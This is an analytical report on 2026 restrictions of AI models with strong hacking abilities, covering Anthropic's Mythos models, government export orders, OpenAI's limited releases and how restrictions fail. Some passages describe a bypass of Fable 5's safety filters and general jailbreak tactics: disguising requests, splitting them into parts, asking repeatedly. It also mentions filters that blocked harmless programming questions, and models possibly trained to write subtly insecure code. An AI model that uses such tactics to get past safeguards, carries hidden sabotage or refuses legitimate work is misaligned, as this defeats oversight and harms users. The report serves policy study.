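On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries that had few partners before, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This fits the head-start argument, since one fix by such an organisation protects many others.

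But Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had about 200 partners, so nearly all defenders went without these tools. A hospital outside the programme benefited if its software supplier was a partner, but it could not use the model to check programs its own staff had written.

### Could cheaper models do the same?

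Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that this work required a secret model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main achievements. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while Anthropic had announced a price of $25 for Mythos Preview to read the same amount. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it completely.

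AISLE gave each model the function that contained the flaw, some facts about how the system used it, and a request to look for security problems. This removed much of the work, because an operating system has millions of lines of code and someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which of them matter. The results show that cheap models can recognise a flaw when given the code that contains it. Fort is clear that the test does not show they could find the flaw in a whole codebase and then build a working attack.

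After a reader questioned the result, AISLE ran another test that also gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. It reported results for six models, with three attempts each. The models found the flaw in the original code every time, but in 12 of 18 attempts they also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Only one model was right every time on both versions. The other five deserve less credit for finding the original flaw, because they also reported flaws in the repaired code.

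False alarms take a lot of time to check in a large search. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all ten but also flags 10% of the safe functions raises 1,009 alarms, 999 of them false. If each takes an hour to check, one person would need about six months to find the ten real flaws.

AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws using whichever models work best, so it stands to gain from its conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Still, it published its transcripts and added the damaging result about repaired code to its article. It had also been finding flaws in important open-source software before Mythos Preview appeared. Fort argues that defenders can search widely with many cheap models and use other software and human experts to sort the results. If so, companies outside Project Glasswing had less reason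 to wait for access.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells security software, tested the missing step by giving five models the whole file containing each flaw instead of only the function. Three were the leading closed models then available from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two came from Chinese developers of open models. Each model made eight attempts at each of the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. In those 80 attempts, the models never gave a fully correct account of the flaw, and they named the right function as their main finding only three times.

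When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. They still had trouble with the OpenBSD flaw, which Google's model missed in all eight attempts. Semgrep's results support the objection to AISLE's test, because models that could recognise at least one of the flaws in isolation missed them when they had to search even a single file.

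Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so it could not measure how much better that model was. Anthropic had also used a more generous procedure, with about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Mythos Preview might also have failed with only eight attempts and a simple prompt.

The best overall assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding flaws from exploiting them, and combines about 15 tests that mostly measure the ability to build exploits. On these tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

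Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the average for 2025, but many of these organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Maintainers had also noticed public tools improving before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, as saying that AI-generated security reports had gone from "slop" to real ones about a month before he spoke.

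AISLE's criticism is less damaging than it first appears. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was one of its main reasons for the restriction. A cheap model that can spot flaws does not remove that danger, though it does weaken the claim that defenders needed Mythos Preview to start looking for them.

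### Publicity, computing power and prices

Critics proposed three commercial explanations for the restriction. One is that calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention, as Willison noted even while he supported the decision. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus accuses Anthropic of repeating a cycle of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2 in 2019. Several people who worked on GPT-2's release, including Anthropic's chief executive, later joined the company. Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement, no disaster followed, and the company was selling a model of the same class two months later.

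Anthropic had a reason to want investors' attention. Its shares began trading in November, about seven months after it announced Mythos Preview, and a company that hopes to sell shares benefits if investors think it has the most powerful model. But Anthropic would have had the same incentive whether or not the model was dangerous, so the incentive doesn't show whether it was.

The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence, because Anthropic kept the model away from most potential attackers during those two months, so even people who thought it was dangerous would have expected no disaster. Marcus would have a better argument if outside tests had shown that the alarm was unfounded, but the British institute and Epoch AI found a real advance, though a narrower one than the publicity suggested.

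Another theory was that Anthropic withheld the model because it didn't have enough computers to serve everyone who would want it. In *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Lee (2026) says this suspicion grew as Anthropic's services became known for reliability problems. Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, says OpenAI told investors the same thing. OpenAI, as a rival, would benefit if investors believed it. Anthropic replied that it had restricted the model purely for safety.

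Finally, Anthropic might have wanted to sell an exclusive product at a high price. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. The partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and a successful attack could cost any of them far more than the model. But a price can also be high because the model is expensive to run, so this evidence fits the computing theory at least as well.

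### What the June release revealed

The explanations imply different next steps for Anthropic. If it was short of computing capacity, it would limit how much everyone used the model until it had more capacity or a cheaper model, and it would have no reason to treat hackers differently from other users. If it was selling exclusivity, it would keep charging more for the restricted version. If it only wanted publicity, it would have little reason to keep restricting the model after the public launch, when the restriction was no longer news. If it was worried about attacks, it would open the model for ordinary work but limit its hacking abilities to people it had vetted.

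On 9 June, the public got Claude Fable 5 with its filters, and the Project Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was selling exclusivity, since partners now paid the same as everyone else. It also suggests that a shortage of computers wasn't the whole explanation. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model at the same price, so a shortage would give no reason to withhold only the version that can hack.

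A shortage of computing power may still have contributed to the original decision. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. If computing power was scarce in June for a model at less than half the price, it was probably scarce in April too. Anthropic may have sincerely wanted the restriction for safety but also partly needed it because of limited capacity. If so, its statement that the motive was purely safety was too strong.

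The publicity theory is the hardest to test, because the attention came whether or not Anthropic wanted it. The company kept restricting the dangerous version after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the latest version is still available only to vetted organisations. If Anthropic had invented the danger to attract attention, it could have dropped the vetting by then, although exclusivity can also help maintain a reputation for powerful models.

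Anthropic's statements about safeguards in the weeks before the release are more awkward for the company. On 22 May, it said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June, it said it had not yet developed them. A week later, it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough for general release. Anthropic is unlikely to have built them in seven days, since outside testers had already spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them.

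Anthropic's statements could be reconciled if it had been describing a better filter than the one it launched. On 2 June, it said the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of defenders. Fable's filters were strong, but they were imprecise and blocked many harmless questions, which Anthropic admitted it had accepted to release the model quickly. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not give it at the time, and a customer who read the June statements one after the other had good reason to suspect that the commercial timetable had affected the company's judgement.

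The filters may also have been weaker than Anthropic hoped. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business analysis that accepts the case for the cautious roll-out, says someone apparently got around them soon after the release. The US government then intervened, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models.

OpenAI restricted comparable abilities without withholding a whole model. Under its Trusted Access programme, it reserved only the less restricted versions of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), it was also helping federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up. Ordinary customers could use GPT-5.5 for writing and programming, while Anthropic's customers had to wait until June for a Mythos-class model. Anthropic then adopted much the same division, and has since opened its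 arrangement for selected biologists to applications from life scientists. OpenAI's approach keeps less from the public, but it depends on filters that work from the first day. Anthropic's approach in April would have protected people even if its filters were poor.

### How much of the justification held up?

Anthropic had good reason to keep an unfiltered Mythos Preview from the general public in April. The model was much better than its predecessors at building exploits, people without security training could use it to do so, and maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws it had found. The British tests do not show that it could have broken into a well-defended bank, but many hospitals, schools and small companies are not well defended. Avoiding an open release under those conditions was well worth a two-month delay.

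The head start was less valuable than Anthropic had suggested. The company had estimated that another developer would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. About three weeks after the announcement, the British institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step simulation in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

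That comparison made the lead look shorter than it was. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, and the newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded six times to GPT-5.5's three. Epoch AI's broader comparison puts Mythos Preview about four months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5, and ordinary users could use GPT-5.5 only with its safeguards in place. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers would have caught up around November, near the short end of Anthropic's estimate. They seem to have done so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since scored 61% on a test of simulated attacks where Mythos Preview had scored 29%, although the two companies' models faced different tasks.

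Partners such as Mozilla used the time to fix hundreds of flaws before criminals had access to a similar model, and those fixes also protect people outside Project Glasswing. In open-source software, however, the programme mostly produced a backlog of flaws waiting to be reviewed and fixed. Anthropic could have achieved more there by paying people to review and repair code than by giving more organisations a tool that found further flaws. Its $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits for using the model.

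The case for withholding the model was weakest for people who had no interest in hacking. Most customers wanted it for programming, research or office work, and Anthropic later allowed those uses with Fable 5 while blocking the dangerous ones. Only Anthropic knew whether its filters were far enough along to do this in April. It had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which was sensible if they were unproven, but a shortage of computers would have led to the same delay.

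Anthropic has since made it easier for defenders to get access. In October, it moved the Glasswing partners into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and lets any security team apply. A small company that maintains important software no longer has to wait for an invitation, though it still needs Anthropic's approval.

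## Why do governments restrict access?

Governments restrict access to AI models for two main reasons, which they often state together. One is to prevent attacks, such as break-ins at hospitals and power companies. The other is to keep a national lead, so that the country's companies earn more than foreign ones and its armed forces have better technology. President Trump gave both reasons in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which describes a cybersecurity effort that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

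Preventing attacks and keeping an economic lead call for different rules. A government that wants to prevent attacks has to worry about anyone who might carry one out, including its own citizens, but it gains nothing by refusing a harmless foreigner. If it wants to keep a lead, it can let its citizens use the model freely, but it may still want to refuse a law-abiding German engineering firm that could use the model to design better turbines than its American competitors.

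Suppose a model has 60 million foreign users and 40 million domestic ones, and one in a million of each group would misuse it for a serious attack. That makes 60 foreign attackers and 40 domestic ones. A ban on foreigners would stop at most 60 attackers and shut out almost 60 million harmless people. Vetting everyone who wants the model's hacking abilities could stop attackers of any nationality, and other users would keep access to its other abilities.

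Real attackers are more concentrated in some countries than in others. Hackers who work for a hostile state are mostly foreigners, and American police can't easily arrest a criminal in Russia. These are good reasons to refuse users in particular countries, but weak reasons to refuse users in a country like Canada.

The argument for restricting access to keep a national lead holds only if rivals can't get an equally good model elsewhere and the country gains more by withholding its model than by selling it. The second condition is doubtful, because foreign customers help pay for the next model, and companies that build their products on an American service come to depend on it. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the restrictions of June 2026 because he wanted America to win the AI race.

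### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners on 9 June 2026. The government soon learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

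At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer that night. Its other models stayed available. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that, as the research firm Gartner noted, no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

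On 26 June, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it again too. For the next few days, these organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public still had no access to the heavily filtered one. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent attacks, because the government had approved the organisations and could not vet the public.

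The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Export law mostly works through published rules, in which the Commerce Department lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence and the countries to which the requirement applies. An exception is the "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, even if the published rules don't require one. The company can face penalties if it exports without one.

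According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters often come before a public rule. A private letter lets the government act within hours without revealing a weakness to attackers, but other companies can't tell what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

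The law also defines "export" more broadly than most people do. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country, so an export rule can apply to an engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

The letter cited two legal powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for this fear, but identified several legal problems.

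One question is whether an AI model counts as "technology". The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name any such item. An earlier rule covered a model's weights, which a company can send abroad as a file. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

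Fable's customers sent questions to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, but never received the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and the industry has relied on that advice ever since. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would hardly be needed if the department already had that power.

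The order was also far broader than the danger it cited. A risk that Russian or Chinese spies will get hold of a model doesn't obviously justify a ban on every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the order ended the immediate dispute but left open whether the department could issue another.

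### Did the order fit its stated reason?

Officials said the order was meant to prevent attacks. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. It had seen Fable find only a few minor, already known flaws this way. Anthropic later reported that GPT-5.5, its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code.

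If these results are right, this technique added almost no risk, because foreigners who lost access to Fable could get the same help from Moonshot. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined Fable's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The government still had a reasonable argument for a short pause. Fable has all of Mythos's hacking abilities behind its filters, so a small hole in the filters might be the first sign of a larger one. Officials could not know on 12 June how much further someone might get with the same trick, and waiting to find out could have been dangerous.

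But this is an argument for suspending everyone's access, not just foreigners'. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one, yet the order allowed Americans to keep using Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Suspending everyone therefore fit the government's stated reason better than the order's terms did. The ban on foreign employees fit it especially badly, since it could have stopped engineers from accessing the model whose filters they needed to repair.

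Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for defence. If Anthropic was right that the technique only helped with routine defensive work, the filter made Fable less useful while adding very little protection.

No public information establishes that the government imposed the order to protect America's economic lead. The government referred to national advantage more clearly when the order ended. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable and "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

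Some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic. Just Security notes that the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and that Commerce did not explain why it had acted against Anthropic alone. The suspicion became less convincing two weeks later, when the government also restricted OpenAI's next model.

Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, officials could have distinguished a trick that finds known flaws from one that unlocks everything Mythos can do. But Anthropic was drafting the scale with other companies,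 including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a developer should not be the final judge of how dangerous its own product is.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

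On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving customers one by one. OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI judged the strongest version, Sol, to be better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out a complete attack.

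OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on its community forum, OpenAI planned a general release for 9 July.

This restriction fits the aim of preventing attacks much better than the order against Anthropic did. Almost all Americans had to wait along with everyone else, whereas a government concerned only with the national lead would have wanted American companies to use the model at once. But the approved companies got nearly two weeks with a model that their American competitors could not use, whether or not anyone in the government intended to give them that advantage.

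In July, the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June executive order had called for. According to CyberScoop, its stated purpose is to help public and private organisations use AI to find and patch security flaws before attackers exploit them. This coordination could reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws that Project Glasswing added to.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made this decision. Quartz, citing CNBC, described Gold Eagle as the body that would approve the partners. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reports that a White House official replied that the government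 doesn't approve private companies' releases, and that the White House called participation voluntary.

Both accounts could be partly true. The executive order invites developers to work with the government to select trusted partners, and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing. A developer could therefore refuse, but after 12 June every developer knew that the Commerce Department might respond with a letter. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, believes a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk (Gao 2026, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). Insurance Journal (2026) had already concluded in June that the administration was creating a licensing regime, which it had disclaimed ten days before the letter.

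Companies also had trouble finding out how to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the list as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. If the purpose is to prevent attacks, the list should include organisations that criminals are likely to target and that can't defend themselves well. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A list of 20 companies can't include many of these organisations, although they might benefit if a listed supplier fixes the software they use.

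### The unpublished framework

The executive order also gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. They finished it on time but did not publish it. On 4 August, they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. During that time, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. These precautions could make it harder for spies or dishonest employees to steal the model before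 release, when a ban on public access would not prevent theft.

The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. If the aim is to prevent attacks, leaving them out is a mistake, because nobody can recall published weights, which makes a review before publication more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The government can't expect a Chinese developer to volunteer for such a review, but it could ask American developers of open models to take part.

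The order requires a classified test of hacking abilities. Officials have a good reason to keep the questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on the test. That risk doesn't explain why the public can't know who makes the decisions, what security a developer must provide, or how to challenge a refusal.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their objection that secrecy favours the largest developers, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. A company that knows the security requirements can build them into its data centres months before a launch, while one that learns of them at the last minute may have to delay its product.

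The advantage is probably narrow for now, because many smaller developers don't have models advanced enough for the framework to cover. It matters most to a newcomer approaching the frontier. The large companies can also benefit from the secrecy without having asked for it, so their advantage is not evidence that they did.

According to Gao, five Democratic senators had also asked how the government judged models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

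At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted this as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new frontier models fits that approach, since Amodei presented it as the company's own decision. By December 2026, developers were making such decisions under voluntary arrangements, but they had seen in June how quickly the government could overrule them.

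### Chinese models and American chips

American restrictions on American models are less useful if people can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good. In June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models at cybersecurity.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several ways the Trump administration had considered restricting Chinese models by early August. An executive order would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department could also use supply chain rules or put the developers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to deal with. According to Axios, listing the developers would effectively cut off American access. The mildest proposal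 was an official advisory discouraging people from using the models.

None of these measures would do much to stop attackers from using a Chinese model. A criminal in another country can download the weights regardless of American law, and one in the United States can do so illegally. American companies are the most likely to obey, including those that would have used the model to find flaws in their own software.

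A stronger security argument is that a Chinese model might harm the people who use it. Its developer could have trained it to write subtly insecure code for certain customers, and running it on American computers would not remove that behaviour. But a ban on all uses is much broader than this danger requires. The government could keep untrusted models out of weapons systems and power stations and still let a small business use one to summarise its emails. Hosts could not be sure of meeting the proposed guarantee, because nobody knows how to prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour. If they took the liability seriously, many of them would probably drop the models.

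The measures are more directly connected to the national lead, because they would push American customers towards American developers. This would raise costs for other American companies. If a software company could replace $10 million a year of Fable use with $3 million of an open model, in line with Mozilla's price comparison, a ban would cost it $7 million a year, while its foreign competitors would keep the saving. The Chinese developer might lose little, since it may earn nothing when an American company runs the free weights itself.

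A restriction could also punish developers that had distilled American models, a practice senior officials were complaining about more loudly that summer. If that were the aim, it would make sense to target the companies there was evidence against instead of every model from China.

The August framework left the question open. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that restrictions on Chinese models were a separate fight. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought that exempting open models could help Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution inferred that the administration worried more about a few closed developers dominating AI than about Chinese competition. If so, the administration had an economic reason not to restrict open models.

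Governments can also restrict the means of building models. Since October 2022, the United States has limited exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chips are easier to control than model weights because nobody can copy a chip over the internet, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. These controls are much better suited to keeping a national lead than to stopping individual attackers. They slow a whole country's industry, including its harmless companies, but don't stop a criminal from downloading a finished model. They may still help prevent attacks by delaying the training of dangerous models whose weights Chinese developers would otherwise publish. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios in June that no other country was close enough to the United States in chip production or data centres to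 make the administration reconsider its approach. A government with such an advantage may think it can safely turn foreign customers away.

### Outside the United States

In June, foreign customers learned that they could lose a product they relied on overnight because of their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. Leicht expected Chinese models, especially open ones, to become an attractive backup for some purposes. A foreign company with its own copy of a model's weights does not have to worry that the US government will switch the model off. A restriction meant to protect America's lead could therefore push some foreign customers toward Chinese models.

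Friendly governments could not count on access either. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in early July, although it already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted model for defenders. Days earlier, the EU had joined an American-led agreement to secure supplies for the AI industry. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted countries to help set the controls so that they could apply similar standards. In August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework.

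At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where possible and build around them otherwise. Cohere sells an alternative to the American models, so it would benefit if governments built around American suppliers.

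The European Union's approach looks more like an attempt to prevent harm. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing. The rules depend on the model, not its users' nationality, and unlike the American framework, they cover open models that pose systemic risk.

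The law is also public, so developers anywhere can read the requirements before they build anything. But while the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, it can't make an American company supply a useful one that the US government has told the company to withhold. A European hospital that needed Mythos in June to check its software had no remedy under European law.

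## How long do restrictions hold, and what do they cost?

Restricting a model can protect a hospital even if the hospital can't use the model either, but only until attackers get an equally capable one. Until then, the hospital can repair its software, but without the model's help. Every argument for restricting access depends on the delay being long enough to matter, including a company's argument that it needs time to recover the cost of training.

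### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a given text, sometimes for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper about it and released the smallest version, which had 124 million weights, but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. It said people might misuse the model to write fake news stories (Synced, 2019), impersonate others and mass-produce spam.

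OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it let outside researchers study the full model. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. However, a person had helped choose which of the model's articles to show. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

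By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-sized copy, and some developers, including Hugging Face, had decided to hold back their own large models. But later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates of Brown University, published a version with 1.5 billion weights, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. By then Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

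OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. It reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but conceded that it could not know about every threat.

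Larger models had already come out, so the restriction no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a model in stages, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

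The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the staged release prevented harm. If the model was never very dangerous, OpenAI would have found no misuse even without holding it back. The previous version makes that explanation more likely, because it was already public and nearly as convincing, and OpenAI had found no cases of misuse.

The case doesn't show that later warnings were false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text, whereas in 2026 outside testers watched Claude Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a company network. The quick replication also doesn't show that others can copy any model in six months. OpenAI had published its method, and two graduates could find enough computing power to repeat it. Training a frontier model now costs far more, and developers keep many of the details secret, but many more companies now have the money and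 staff to try.

### Four ways restrictions fail

A rival may build an equally capable model and let people use it more freely, and the first developer can't prevent this. The rival's customers can then get around the original restriction. If the rival publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do the same.

The weights may also leak. Hackers or a dishonest employee could steal them, or someone who received them legitimately could pass them on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. If the thieves keep the weights secret, the restriction fails only against them. If they post the weights online, anyone can copy them, and the restriction can't be restored.

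Even without the weights, users may get past the safeguards by disguising a harmful request, dividing it into innocent-looking parts, or repeating it until the model complies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an open model from DeepSeek for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and overcame the model's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. With a hosted model, the developer can repair the filter once it notices the problem, as Anthropic did with Fable. The restriction then fails for only days or weeks, though an attacker can keep whatever the model has produced.

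Finally, vetted users may leak their access by sharing a password, selling an account or letting criminals steal one. The more users there are, the harder this is to prevent. If 200 organisations each gave 50 employees access to a restricted model, and one account in a thousand leaked each month, outsiders would gain about ten accounts a month. The developer can close an account when it notices strange behaviour, so a leaked account is usually a smaller failure than a theft of the weights.

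An attacker needs only one of these to work. If a developer's filters fail in the first week, its restrictions won't provide six months of protection, even if it expects its nearest rival to take six months to release a similar model. The rival's release still limits how long the protection can last, because even perfect security around one model won't keep people from using another.

### How far behind are open models?

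The gap between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of that limit. On its index of general capability, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with an October 2025 estimate of three months. The eight-point gap on the index was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

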